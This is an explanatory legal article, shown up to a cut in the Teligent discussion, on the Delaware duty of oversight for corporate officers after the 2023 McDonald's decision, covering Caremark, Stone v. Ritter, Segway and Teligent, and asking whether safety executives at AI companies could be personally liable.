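# Officers' duty of oversight after the 2023 McDonald's decision, and whether AI safety executives could be personally liable

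## What directors and officers owe a Delaware company

Directors and officers run a corporation for its stockholders, and the law of the state where it is incorporated determines their duties to it. More than half of the largest US public companies are incorporated in Delaware. One duty that Delaware judges developed for directors is the duty of oversight, which requires a good faith effort to learn of serious problems in the company and respond to them. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery, the Delaware trial court that hears most such disputes, held in a case about McDonald's that officers owe this duty too.

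The ruling is relevant to a small group of people at the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, several of which have put one person in charge of safety, responsible scaling or risk. Whether that person could owe damages for ignoring a warning depends on ordinary company law, most of which predates the AI industry.

### Who runs a company

Stockholders elect the directors, who act together as a board. Officers are the senior managers who run all or part of the company day to day, such as the chief executive, the chief financial officer or the head of human resources. One person can be both a director and an officer, as most chief executives are. Delaware's company statute places every corporation's business under the management or direction of its board, and in a large company the board only has time to direct. Vice Chancellor Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's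 Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, quoted an estimate from the legal literature that boards meet roughly six to ten times a year. Senior officers are at work every day, so directors depend on them for most of what they know about the company.

Delaware law sets the duties of a Delaware corporation's directors wherever the company does business. McDonald's has its headquarters in Chicago, and AmSouth, a bank whose directors won an important oversight case in 2006, had its head office in Alabama, but both were Delaware corporations. Companies choose the state partly for its courts. The Court of Chancery sits without a jury, its judges specialise in company disputes and explain their decisions at length, and appeals go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court. The court dates from 1792, and the takeover fights of the 1980s made it nationally prominent (Quillen and Hanrahan, *A Short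 History of the Court of Chancery*, 1993). Its decisions in those fights relied largely on fiduciary duty, an old idea from the law of trusts that a person who manages something for other people must put those people's interests first.

### Care, loyalty and bad faith

Directors owe the company two fiduciary duties, and the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the same ones. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in what they honestly believe to be the company's interests.

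Judges enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors decided on an informed basis and in good faith, and it does not ask whether the decision was wise. Chancellor Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, wrote that even a decision a judge thinks "stupid" or "egregious" does not create liability if the process behind it was rational or a good faith effort to serve the company. He reasoned that judges and juries are poorly placed to second-guess business choices, and that stockholders who want better judgment can elect other directors.

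Liability therefore depends on how badly someone behaved and in what state of mind, and ordinary carelessness is not enough. The Walt Disney Company hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995 and dismissed him the next year with a severance package that Morris James' *Disney Ruling Affirmed* (2006) put at $130 million. Stockholders sued and lost at trial. According to the law firm Potter Anderson (2006), the trial court considered the defendants at most "ordinarily negligent" in the hiring.

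Gross negligence breaches the duty of care. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had been grossly negligent when they approved the sale of the company after considering it for two hours and without knowing what the company was worth.

Bad faith is worse still, because it involves knowing that one has a duty and disregarding it. The bankruptcy trustee of an airline, Tower Air, alleged that its officers did nothing when the company's own director of safety told them of faulty aircraft maintenance and missing repair records. In 2005 a federal appeals court let the claim proceed, reasoning that only bad faith could explain such passivity. If the officers had left the safety director's reports unread through disorganisation, they might have been merely careless.

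In the Disney case the Delaware Supreme Court used its 2006 opinion to fix the boundary. At one end it put a wish to harm the company, which is plainly bad faith, and at the other gross negligence, which without more never is. Between them lies what the court called "a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities", and the court held that this too is bad faith, even where the person has no money at stake and no wish to do harm. The stockholders had asked the court to treat a badly informed decision as a decision made in bad faith. The court refused, partly because of a Delaware statute that lets a company's charter remove directors' liability to pay money for careless conduct but not for conduct in bad faith. If gross negligence counted as bad faith, that protection, which lawyers call exculpation, would be worth nothing. (Since August 2022 a charter can give officers a narrower version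 of it.)

### The duty of oversight

The duty of oversight deals with harder cases than bad board decisions, ones where the loss came from something the directors did not know about or did nothing about.

The line of oversight cases begins with *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963). Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment, had more than 31,000 employees, and left most prices to its department managers. From 1956 some of its staff fixed prices and rigged bids with competitors, and the company and four employees pleaded guilty. Stockholders argued that the directors should have had a system to catch such conduct. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim in an opinion by Justice Wolcott. Directors could trust their staff, and had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage", until something gave them cause for suspicion. The directors' prompt action once a grand jury investigation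 gave them grounds for suspicion also helped their case. A director who ignored "obvious danger signs" could still be liable, and Wolcott's wording covered signs missed through inattention as well as signs ignored on purpose. Later courts have been more lenient about inattention.

For three decades, boards could read *Allis-Chalmers* as not requiring them to look for wrongdoing, until Allen rejected that reading in the Caremark case. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of Medicare or Medicaid patients, and Caremark, a health care company, had paid doctors who were in a position to refer patients to it. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and the affair cost it about $250 million. Stockholders sued the directors, and when the suit came up for settlement, Allen had to assess the strength of the claims and therefore what directors owe. Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith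 to ensure that the company has a reporting system that can bring important information to senior management and the board. How detailed the system should be is a matter of business judgment. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight would show the lack of good faith that liability requires.

By that measure the Caremark directors faced little risk of liability. The company had written guidelines on contracts with doctors, an internal audit plan and a confidential ethics hotline, and lawyers had advised the board that its contracts were lawful. Allen called the claims "extremely weak" and approved a settlement that consisted of modest changes in compliance procedures. He wrote that the theory behind the suit was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which a plaintiff might hope to win. He thought this difficulty was good because it would make qualified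 people more willing to serve on boards.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit against the directors of AmSouth. The bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its employees failed to report suspicious transactions, including some linked to a Ponzi scheme that used accounts at a Tennessee branch. In an opinion by Justice Holland, the court affirmed the dismissal of the suit and held that a failure of oversight is a breach of the duty of loyalty, even if the director gained nothing by it, because liability requires bad faith. Plaintiffs therefore have to prove much more than carelessness, but if they do, exculpation does not protect the defendant.

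*Stone v. Ritter* also gave the duty its present two-part form, and Laster's opinion in the McDonald's case attaches plain names to the parts:

- An **information-systems claim** alleges that the defendant made no good faith effort to set up a way of learning about problems. It descends from *Caremark*.
- A **red-flags claim** alleges that signs of serious trouble reached the defendant, who consciously ignored them. It descends from *Allis-Chalmers*.

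A more recent case, about the drug company Teligent, involved both kinds of claim. Teligent could not sell its products without the approval of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the complaint, its board never set up any system for reporting on compliance with FDA rules, and the minutes of 30 audit committee meetings between 2017 and 2021 did not mention the subject. Those allegations support an information-systems claim. The complaint also alleged that the board learned of an FDA letter listing possible violations in 2017, and of another such letter and a formal warning in 2019, which support a red-flags claim. In *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, Chancellor McCormick (2025) let the case against the directors go forward, but repeated that under either theory a plaintiff has to show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

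Knowledge is hard to prove, and few oversight claims have succeeded. A badly working system will usually defeat an information-systems claim, and a slow or clumsy response will often defeat a red-flags claim, because people who try and fail have not consciously disregarded their duty. However, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* described courts as more receptive to these claims in the preceding few years.

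### Who sues, and what a court decides first

When directors or officers breach their duties, the company suffers the loss and owns the claim. A suit that a stockholder brings on the company's behalf is called a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company.

If a court orders a director to pay the company $10 million, a stockholder with 1% of the shares gains about $100,000, before legal costs. Someone with $5,000 of stock in a company worth $100 billion gains about 50 cents. Few people would sue for that, so plaintiffs tend to be pension funds and other institutions, or individuals whose lawyers expect the court to award a fee. In *Caremark* the plaintiffs' lawyers received $816,000 in fees for a settlement that Allen thought had produced only a modest benefit.

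Because the claim belongs to the company, the board normally decides whether to sue. Under the demand requirement, a stockholder must therefore first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because the directors could not consider the request impartially. A stockholder suing directors will try to show that they would probably be liable themselves, and so could not be impartial. The complaint must show this with specific facts, before the plaintiff can use the court's power to demand documents and testimony from the other side. The suit in *Stone v. Ritter* failed because the plaintiffs conceded that no red flags had reached the board, and their complaint did not show that the directors had utterly failed to set up controls.

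The demand requirement protects officers more than directors. If the board behaved properly and only an officer ignored a warning, the directors face no liability themselves, so a court will usually let them decide whether the company sues. Vice Chancellor Laster regarded the requirement as the main barrier to stockholder suits over officers' oversight.

The demand requirement does not apply when the company itself sues, which can happen after a bankruptcy. After Teligent went bankrupt, the bankruptcy court appointed an administrator to run what was left of it, and the administrator took over a stockholder's suit. The administrator did not have to argue about demand and had full access to the company's records, including managers' emails. McCormick was not surprised, given those advantages, that most of the case survived.

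Most of the important opinions on oversight decide a motion to dismiss, the request to throw out the case that defendants usually make at the start. The judge assumes that the specific facts in the complaint are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether the plaintiff could win under any reasonably conceivable set of circumstances. In a derivative suit the complaint must also satisfy the demand requirement, which calls for more detail. A plaintiff who survives the motion can gather evidence and proceed towards a trial, and the case often settles. Denying the motion is not a finding that anyone did anything wrong, because the judge has heard no witnesses and found no facts at that stage.

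### The gap in 2022

At the end of 2022, the duty of oversight was settled law for directors, but no Delaware court had expressly held that officers owe it too. *Stone v. Ritter* had described the duty only in terms of directors.

Before the 2023 McDonald's decision, there were strong hints that officers owed a duty of oversight. *Gantler* had held that officers owe the same duties as directors, with little apparent reason to exclude oversight, and the Tower Air claim was against officers. The closest Delaware precedent was a 2009 decision that allowed claims over a huge accounting fraud to proceed against three senior officers of the insurer AIG. But all three also sat on its board, so a defendant could argue that they had been sued as directors.

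Part of the explanation is procedural. Until 2004, the statute that gave Delaware courts power over the directors of Delaware companies did not cover their officers. The stockholders' suit over Allis-Chalmers named the four employees who had pleaded guilty, but they were never served and never appeared, and the Delaware court could not make them answer questions. Even after the legislature changed the rule, stockholders were slow to sue officers, and Laster noted in 2023 that such suits had become more frequent only recently.

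## January to March 2023: the McDonald's case

The question came before the court through David Fairhurst, an officer with no seat on the board. He ran human resources at McDonald's as Global Chief People Officer from 2015 until the company dismissed him in November 2019. Three benefit funds of a Teamsters union local and an individual stockholder sued him on the company's behalf, together with the former chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, and nine directors. Before suing, stockholders had used their right to inspect company records, so Laster could read board minutes and internal memoranda alongside the complaint.

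### What the stockholders alleged

McDonald's and its franchisees employed more than two million people, over half of them women. In 2015, after sales fell for the first time in twelve years, the board made Easterbrook chief executive to turn the company round. He promoted Fairhurst, a close friend from the London office. The plaintiffs alleged that the two men encouraged a party atmosphere at the Chicago headquarters, which had an open bar, and that male executives routinely made women uncomfortable at the weekly happy hours there. Former managers said that human resources ignored complaints about colleagues and executives, and that some staff feared retaliation for complaining.

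Other warnings were public. In October 2016 more than a dozen restaurant workers filed complaints of harassment and retaliation with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work. Later that month workers in over thirty cities walked out to draw attention to the complaints. A second round of complaints followed in May 2018, and in September workers in ten cities held a one-day strike. That December Senator Tammy Duckworth wrote to Easterbrook about harassment in the restaurants.

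Fairhurst's own behaviour was part of the evidence. In November 2018, at a party for human resources staff, he pulled a female employee onto his lap in front of more than thirty colleagues, several of whom reported him. An employee then described an earlier incident, from December 2016, that had never reached the compliance department. McDonald's had a zero-tolerance policy, but Easterbrook proposed a lighter penalty and the board's audit committee approved it. Fairhurst gave up half of his target bonus for 2018 and signed a "Last Chance" letter, which recorded that his misconduct had put the company "at significant risk". He kept his job until November 2019, when the board dismissed him for cause. Laster thought it reasonable to infer that he had harassed someone again.

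Less than two weeks later, workers filed a class action over harassment in the restaurants, and another group sued in April 2020. The stockholders argued that neglect by the company's leaders had led to lawsuits, lost trust and a damaged reputation. They brought only a red-flags claim and did not allege that Fairhurst had failed to set up a reporting system.

Fairhurst answered that Delaware law put no duty of oversight on officers. In a brief available on Docket Alarm, his lawyers added that the only red flags in the case were ones the board had allegedly ignored, and that the plaintiffs had not tried to allege bad faith or shown why the board could not decide for itself whether to sue him. On 26 January 2023 Laster rejected all these arguments except the last, which he left for a later ruling.

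### Why officers owe the duty

Laster considered whether the reasons Allen gave in *Caremark* for putting the duty on directors also applied to officers. Allen's first reason was that company law takes the board's role seriously. Laster saw no cause to take officers' role less seriously, since they run the business. Allen's second reason was that a board cannot supervise without timely information. Officers supply most of that information, so they have to collect it, and they also need it for their own decisions. Allen had written of systems that let management and the board, "each within its scope", reach informed judgments.

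The third reason was the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, under which a convicted company can earn credit for an effective compliance programme. Under the guidelines, "high-level personnel", including executive officers, should make sure that the programme exists, and the people who run it day to day should have direct access to the board. The guidelines helped create the post of chief compliance officer. Laster pointed out that on Fairhurst's theory, even that officer would owe no duty of oversight.

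The argument from information is the strongest of the three. The guidelines concern how a court punishes a company, which is a different question from what an officer owes stockholders, although Allen had used them in the same way for directors. On red flags, Laster relied on Allen's remark that neither boards nor "senior officers" do wrong merely by trusting employees when they have no grounds for suspicion. He inferred that senior officers who do have such grounds could be liable. The remark is weak support for that inference because it covers only when officers are not at fault. But the practical reasoning behind the inference is hard to dispute, since full-time managers are better placed to spot trouble than directors who meet a few times a year.

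He next relied on precedent. In *Gantler v. Stephens*, the Delaware Supreme Court held that officers owe the same fiduciary duties as directors (Jacobs, 2009). Directors owe a duty of oversight, so officers must owe one too. The logic is sound if *Gantler* means what it appears to mean, but the plaintiffs in that case complained of active obstruction rather than a failure of oversight. First Niles Financial, the holding company of a single-branch savings bank in Ohio, had put itself up for sale. Its chief executive and treasurer, who stood to lose from a sale, allegedly sabotaged the process by never giving one bidder the documents it had asked for, and the bidder withdrew.

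Jacobs noted that the parties did not dispute that officers' and directors' duties were identical, and the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) called the statement a minor feature of the case. In *Fiduciary Incongruity*, Skinner (2016) found important questions unanswered. A commentator at the law firm Allen Matkins objected that officers, unlike directors, are agents of the company, so their duties come from agency law.

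These criticisms did not help Fairhurst. The Supreme Court had followed its statement with the words "We now explicitly so hold", so a trial judge could hardly treat it as an aside. And an officer gains nothing by being held to an agent's duties instead of a director's, because agency law is more demanding.

Laster's third ground was agency law. An agent acts for a principal and under the principal's control. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the subject, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or they are material to the agent's duties. Laster reasoned that a red flag is by definition such a fact.

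The Court of Chancery had applied a similar rule to officers after a full trial. Strine (2010), in *Hampshire Group, Limited v. Ludwig Kuttner, Charles Clayton and Roger Clark*, considered the conduct of two finance officers at a clothing company whose founder and chief executive, Kuttner, had let more than a decade of expense claims pile up. The board failed to make him file them and left his subordinates to process them. Clark, the more junior officer, spent long hours on the claims, struck out tens of thousands of dollars and took his doubts to his superiors, but some improper expenses still got through. Strine held that Clark had processed the claims in good faith, and that neither he nor Clayton, the chief financial officer, owed damages over them.

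Both men did breach their duties in a much smaller matter, by knowingly letting the company misrecord tuition payments for Kuttner's assistant as charitable donations. Strine held that they should have taken the matter to the board, and that knowingly falsifying the company's books was disloyal. He also rejected the company's argument that the two men should have to prove their loyalty because they depended on Kuttner for their jobs. He wrote that such a rule would put the same burden on every subordinate whose chief executive had an interest in the matter.

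Hampshire firmly supports a duty to speak up, but offers less support for a duty to set up a system for gathering information. Laster connected the two by reasoning that an officer who must provide information must first make some effort to gather it.

His fourth ground was the board's need to hold officers accountable. He reasoned that a board would correct or replace an officer who told it that the job did not include gathering information, reporting on it or responding to red flags. But directors often learn of such a failure only after the damage is done. If officers owed no duty of oversight, neither the board nor a bankruptcy trustee could sue them for the loss.

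By the same argument, an officer can be liable when the directors are not. A board may tell an officer to set up a reporting system and reasonably believe that the officer has done so. Delaware's corporation statute lets directors rely in good faith on what officers report to them. If the reports are worthless and the directors have no reason to know it, only the officer has failed.

A board does have other remedies, and Laster accepted that it might consider firing an officer enough. He also accepted that reasonable people can disagree about whether stockholders should be able to bring these claims, and his argument is much stronger for suits by the company itself. The McDonald's board had shown it was willing to sue a former officer when the company sued Easterbrook in August 2020, alleging that he had lied to its investigators about relationships with employees. In December 2021 he agreed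 to return or forfeit cash and stock worth $105 million. The settlement released the company's other claims against him, so Laster had to dismiss Easterbrook from the stockholders' suit.

### The earlier cases

Federal courts had already faced the question in bankruptcies, where a trustee takes over the failed company's legal claims. In the 2005 Tower Air case, the appeals court let the claim over ignored maintenance warnings go ahead, observing that "Lives are on the line". In a footnote, it left open whether the officers' alleged failure to tell the directors about the maintenance problems was irrational or merely inattentive. Laster described Tower Air as a case in which a red-flags claim and an information-systems claim both got past the first stage, but he acknowledged that these labels were his own.

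Three years later the trustee of World Health Alternatives sued Brian Licastro, its former vice president of operations and in-house lawyer. The trustee alleged that the company had published false financial reports and that Licastro should have set up a system that could catch them. Licastro argued, as Fairhurst later would, that only directors owe such a duty, and lost. The companies were Florida corporations, but the judge found no Florida authority and looked to Delaware law for guidance. A California bankruptcy court took the same approach in 2016 in AWTR Liquidation, where the trustee had not clearly separated what the defendants did as officers from what they did as directors.

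None of these rulings bound the Court of Chancery, and none followed a trial. Tower Air came a year before *Stone v. Ritter* set the modern test for oversight. Still, the rulings show the idea was not new, and the courts that had considered it had reached the same view.

The nearest Delaware authority was the 2009 AIG decision, another of Strine's. The complaint gave few details of what two of the officers, Matthews and Tizzio, had personally done in the accounting fraud. Strine inferred that they knew about it because both had long been in charge of the areas where it took place. He also found it reasonable to infer that they had hidden what they knew from the independent directors, despite a duty to speak. That is very close to an officer's duty of oversight. But Strine had upheld the claims against them as directors, and Laster concluded that the case neither established the duty for officers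 nor ruled it out.

Laster also found a hint of an officers' duty of oversight that neither side had cited. In a 2018 dispute over the sale of the drug maker Akorn, the judge noted that its chief executive chaired a committee on quality and received reports on quality problems but never read them. The judge wrote in a footnote that one plausible inference was that the chief executive had consciously disregarded the problems.

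### How far an officer's duty extends

A board oversees the whole company, as does a chief executive and, Laster thought, probably a chief compliance officer. Other officers have a narrower duty based on their area of responsibility. The chief financial officer must make a good faith effort to set up reasonable information systems for the company's finances, and the chief legal officer must do so for legal matters. The head of sales is responsible for neither. The board can change these responsibilities as it likes, so an officer's actual assignment matters more than the title.

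The duty to respond to red flags generally has the same boundaries. An officer who sees one within his or her own area must deal with it or report it upward. Officers usually have no such duty outside their area, but Laster wrote that any officer might have a duty to report a red flag that is "sufficiently prominent". He added that an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot dismiss it as "not in my area".

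The exception is vague. Laster described the red flag as prominent in one passage and "particularly egregious" in another, but a confidential memo about a grave danger would be egregious and hardly prominent. His wording was tentative throughout, and he did not have to apply the exception because harassment was squarely within Fairhurst's area. Later judges may follow these remarks but are not bound by them. Where the exception applies, it seems to require only that the officer tell someone more senior, since an officer has no authority to fix another department's problems.

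### Bad faith or gross negligence

Laster next had to decide how badly an officer must behave to be liable. The plaintiffs had described their claim as a breach of the duty of care, under which an officer could owe damages for a grossly negligent failure of oversight. If the rule for directors applied instead, the plaintiffs would need to show bad faith.

He took the argument for the lower bar seriously. In early law, *Allis-Chalmers* allowed for liability when danger signs were missed through inattention, and parts of Allen's opinion in *Caremark* also supported it. Stricter treatment of officers than of directors might also be justified because officers work full time, know far more about their areas and are paid much more for it. If officers' duties come from agency law, even ordinary negligence might be enough for liability, and scholars had argued for years over whether it should be.

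The strongest argument came from the exculpation statute. When the legislature extended exculpation to officers in August 2022, it covered claims that stockholders bring on their own behalf but not claims brought by the company or on its behalf, which include oversight claims. One could infer that the legislature wanted officers to remain liable to the company for gross negligence, including in oversight.

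Laster weighed this against Allen's reasons for protecting directors, and similar reasons. For example, judges already know how events turned out, and at a large company one person's liability can far exceed that person's means. He observed that Delaware courts generally find these reasons more persuasive. In recent cases on officers' duty of care, they had chosen the company-law standard of gross negligence over the agency standard of simple negligence.

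Those cases only partly support Laster. They show that Delaware judges tend to treat officers as they treat directors, but the judges applied a gross negligence standard, which Laster rejected for oversight.

Laster answered the statutory argument by distinguishing acts from omissions. People usually blame a harmful act more than a failure to act, so the legislature might have meant to preserve officers' liability for grossly negligent decisions without addressing oversight. This is the weakest step in the opinion because, as he acknowledged, Delaware courts treat a conscious decision to do nothing like any other decision. His conclusion rests on the parallel with directors. If *Gantler* gives officers the same duty, it makes sense to hold them to the same standard of liability.

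He therefore held that an officer is liable only for consciously failing to make a good faith effort to set up information systems or consciously ignoring red flags. The Delaware Supreme Court could still disagree.

The practical gap between gross negligence and bad faith is narrower than the names suggest, because in Delaware company law gross negligence already means something like recklessness. One judge described it as a "devil-may-care attitude". An officer falls between the two standards if they were recklessly indifferent to their duties without quite knowing that they were neglecting them. Someone who never opens the reports might be an example, although the Akorn footnote shows that a judge may infer conscious disregard from that behaviour.

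*Hampshire* may offer another way to avoid having to prove bad faith. Strine wrote in that case that an officer could owe damages for a grossly negligent failure to pass on information, a standard the parties had accepted without argument. Laster described the ruling without criticising it. A company suing its own officer might therefore present the officer's silence as a grossly negligent breach of an agent's duty to inform. The January opinion does not settle whether that would work.

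### The case against Fairhurst

The plaintiffs had alleged a breach of the duty of care, which was not enough under the standard Laster had just adopted. He declined to dismiss the claim for that reason alone, because Delaware plaintiffs must plead facts but are not bound by a wrong legal label, and no Delaware court had previously said that an oversight claim against an officer requires bad faith. The alleged facts still had to support an inference that Fairhurst knew of evidence of misconduct and consciously failed to act on it, in a way "sustained, systematic, or striking" enough to amount to bad faith.

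Fairhurst's knowledge was easier to show. His job was to know what was happening among the company's employees, so the complaints and walkout of October 2016 were "massive red flags" for him. Laster thought it unreasonable to infer that the head of human resources had not known about them. That answered the argument that the red flags were warnings to the board rather than to Fairhurst, because the same event can be a warning to both.

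The judge relied on three things to infer bad faith. The first was Fairhurst's own conduct. Someone who harasses employees, and does it again after a final warning, might well ignore harassment by others. The second was the allegation that his department ignored complaints and that staff feared retaliation. The third was that the documents McDonald's had produced contained no sign that Fairhurst raised harassment with the directors before June 2019, or that the company took meaningful action before January 2019.

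The first inference was fair at that stage of the case, but it would not have been certain at trial, since a man who behaves badly himself can still handle other people's complaints properly. Fairhurst is also an unusual defendant, because most officers accused of ignoring a warning will not have committed the misconduct it concerned. A plaintiff suing one of them will need other evidence of what the officer was thinking.

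The gap in the records could matter to any officer. Stockholders who inspect a company's files will look for proof that officers reported warnings upward. If they find no proof, a judge may infer that the officers didn't report any.

The claim was weaker for 2019. Fairhurst helped write a June memorandum to a board committee about the company's response, and he presented to the committee in June and September. His department must have been involved in the new policies and training. Laster could not infer from this that Fairhurst was still ignoring the problem. But the board had only recently disciplined Fairhurst, and it dismissed him by November, so he might have been taking part only for appearances. Laster left the end date of any liability for later, since he did not need to settle it to deny the motion to dismiss.

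Fairhurst's own harassment was a separate breach of the duty of loyalty, because a harasser acts for selfish reasons and not for the company. Fairhurst objected that he had never meant to harm McDonald's. Laster replied that bad faith doesn't require a wish to do harm. An officer also acts in bad faith by pursuing any other purpose at the company's expense, whether the motive is greed, lust or pride.

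In 2018, a New York court had held that the duty of loyalty covers only acts directly against the employer, such as embezzlement, and not harassment. Laster answered that Delaware's duty is broader, and that harassment works against the company anyway by injuring its staff and exposing it to lawsuits. He did not expect a flood of employment disputes in his court, because the claim belongs to the company and a victim cannot bring it.

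To prove the harassment claim, the plaintiffs had to show only what Fairhurst himself had done. The oversight claim concerned other people's conduct across a huge company, so it depended on what he knew about that conduct and whether he chose to ignore it.

### 1 March 2023

Five weeks later, the nine directors won their own motion to dismiss. Laster (2023), in *Opinion Dismissing Claims Against Director Defendants*, accepted that red flags had reached them. The second round of EEOC complaints, the ten-city strike and the senator's letter together amounted to one red flag. The clearest red flag came in December 2018, when the directors learned that the executive in charge of preventing harassment had committed it twice.

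Laster held that a red flag does not have to concern a "mission critical" risk, although litigants in recent oversight cases had focused on whether a risk was of that kind. The phrase comes from *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim that the board of the food company Blue Bell had no system for monitoring food safety. Laster pointed out that the phrase appears once in that decision, in the discussion of an information-systems claim. A director or officer who learns of evidence that the company is suffering or will suffer harm has to respond, whatever part of the business it comes from. (Whether evidence of harm is enough when nobody has broken the law is a separate question.) The importance of the risk is still relevant as evidence, because a court can more easily infer bad faith when someone ignores a danger central to the business.

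He also explained that one warning can be enough if it is striking. His example was a devastating plane crash after which the board does nothing to investigate safety.

The claim against the directors failed because they had responded. Until the end of 2018 they received routine litigation reports that mentioned the complaints but, as far as the records showed, investigated nothing. In January 2019 the company's top lawyer reported to a board committee on the complaints and the strike, and in June the committee held a special meeting on harassment. By then management was reviewing its policy, had brought in a national organisation against sexual violence as an adviser, and was adding training for restaurant staff and a hotline for employees of franchisees. It had also stopped requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration.

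These steps may not have worked. In May 2019 the board heard of another round of EEOC complaints, similar to those of the year before. But Laster wrote, "Whether the response fixed the problem is not the test." Directors must make a good faith effort, but they cannot guarantee success. Even a weak or grossly negligent response would not have made them liable.

Timing explains much of the difference between the two rulings. The directors received their clearest warning in December 2018 and were dealing with it by January 2019. On the facts alleged, Fairhurst had been on notice since October 2016 and had done nothing about it for more than two years.

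The plaintiffs had also challenged three decisions by the board: promoting Easterbrook, giving Fairhurst a last chance, and dismissing Easterbrook without cause, which let him leave with a package that the company valued at about $47.5 million. Laster thought all three were debatable, but the business judgment rule protected them because nothing in the complaint suggested that the directors had acted in bad faith or for their own benefit.

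The dismissal of the claims against the directors also ended the case against Fairhurst. The plaintiffs had never asked the board to sue him. They argued that this was excused because all nine directors faced a substantial risk of liability themselves, and because the claims against them were too entangled with the claim against Fairhurst for them to consider it impartially. Laster (2023), in *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*, agreed that such an argument could work in principle, but found that it failed here because the directors no longer faced any claims.

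The test he applied comes from a 2021 Delaware Supreme Court decision. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2023), a court considers whether each director gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability. Any one of these disqualifies a director, and if at least half of the board is disqualified, the stockholder can sue without asking the board first. The McDonald's plaintiffs had based their argument on the directors' likelihood of liability.

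No court found Fairhurst liable in this suit. Laster had decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim, and he then dismissed the claim before anyone tested them at a trial. The dismissal was final only for the plaintiffs named in the case. It was no ruling that Fairhurst had done his job, and it did not stop the company from suing him. (The order states that McDonald's had dismissed him without cause, but both of the longer opinions say that it was for cause.)

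Laster had pointed to this barrier to stockholder suits in January. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) concluded that stockholders with a complaint about an officer would more often ask to inspect company records, or ask the board to act, than go straight to court.

The law firm also thought that the dismissal raised questions about the January opinion's weight as precedent. The suit would have failed on the demand requirement whether or not officers owe a duty of oversight, so the holding was arguably unnecessary to the result. But the duty was the main issue in the January motion, and Laster could not have ruled for the plaintiffs on their oversight claim without deciding it. The Court of Chancery has since considered oversight claims against officers of the scooter maker Segway and of Teligent.

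## December 2023 to 2026: how courts have applied the duty to officers

The McDonald's rulings established that officers owe a duty of oversight, but the suit ended before anyone had to prove a breach. Between December 2023 and August 2026, the Court of Chancery ruled on claims against officers in four more oversight cases. In two, Segway and Teligent, the company was the plaintiff, and the court had to assess what each officer had done. Stockholders brought the other two, against leaders of eXp and Boeing. In those cases, the result for most of the officers depended on whether the board was fit to decide about suing them.

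### Segway: ordinary business trouble

Judy Cai joined Segway, which makes personal transportation devices, as vice president of finance in 2015, the year a subsidiary of the Chinese company Ninebot bought it. She became interim president that December and president in 2018, and remained responsible for the company's accounts and taxes. Segway took in about $35 million in 2015, but by 2020 its own line of devices brought in only $3.5 million a year. It closed its headquarters in 2020 and ended Cai's employment that November. Ninebot's managers then allegedly found that the figures she had given them did not match Segway's records, and that Segway had not properly recorded more than $5 million that customers owed it.

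Segway sued Cai in December 2022, alleging that she knew about problems with customers and a growing backlog of unpaid bills, ignored them and did not tell the board. The judge, Vice Chancellor Will, at first assumed that the claim was for breach of the duty of care, but Segway's lawyers insisted that Cai had breached her duty of oversight by ignoring red flags.

In *Segway Inc. v. Cai* (2023), Vice Chancellor Will dismissed Segway's suit. Segway seemed to think that the McDonald's opinion had set a lower standard for claims against officers than for claims against directors. Will called this "a distressing reading of our law". Vice Chancellor Laster had held in McDonald's that officers are liable for oversight failures only if they acted in bad faith, and Will saw nothing in his opinion to support a lower standard.

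Cai ran the company's finances, so the alleged problems were mostly in her area. What defeated the claim was the kind of problem they were. Segway did not allege that she had overlooked improper accounting, fraud or any other serious breach of the law. It complained of unnamed customers, weaker sales and slower payment, which Will regarded as everyday business problems. She also found no facts suggesting bad faith. Officers can do their honest best and still preside over a decline, and Delaware already has the duty of care and the business judgment rule to deal with bad business decisions. (In a footnote she added that a care claim would have failed too, because Segway had not described gross negligence.)

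The receivables might have supported a stronger claim if Segway had alleged that Cai knew the books were wrong. Strine had held in *Hampshire* that knowingly falsifying a company's books is disloyal. Segway instead treated the discrepancy as a sign of how bad sales and collections had become, which made it one of the company's ordinary business problems.

Will's description of a red flag was narrower than Laster's. She looked for evidence of illegality, and wrote that a plaintiff must at least show that the officer made no good faith effort to monitor "central compliance risks within her remit". Laster had written in March 2023 that evidence of serious harm to the company calls for a response, whatever part of the business it comes from. The results differ when an officer ignores a danger that breaks no law. Will did not have to resolve the difference in Segway, because without bad faith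 Cai would have won under either version.

### Teligent: what two officers did not tell the board

The Teligent case produced the first detailed ruling on officers who allegedly knew of legal violations and said nothing. Between September 2016 and August 2021, the FDA sent the drug company nine letters about its manufacturing. Four of them listed possible violations that inspectors had seen, rising from five in the first list to fifteen in the last. In a formal warning in November 2019, the FDA called Teligent's products "adulterated". The company filed for bankruptcy six weeks after the last letter.

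The most important emails date from the first inspection. FDA staff arrived unannounced on 12 September 2016 and issued their list four days later. The board met within a week. Before the meeting, the chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, wrote to the chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, that the slides for the directors had nothing about the inspection and "we should probably have something in there, no?" Richardson agreed that they needed to "advise", but opposed adding it to the slides because he thought that "formal slides tend to indicate we know exactly where we are going". He added that the two of them had to be "aligned on what we say".

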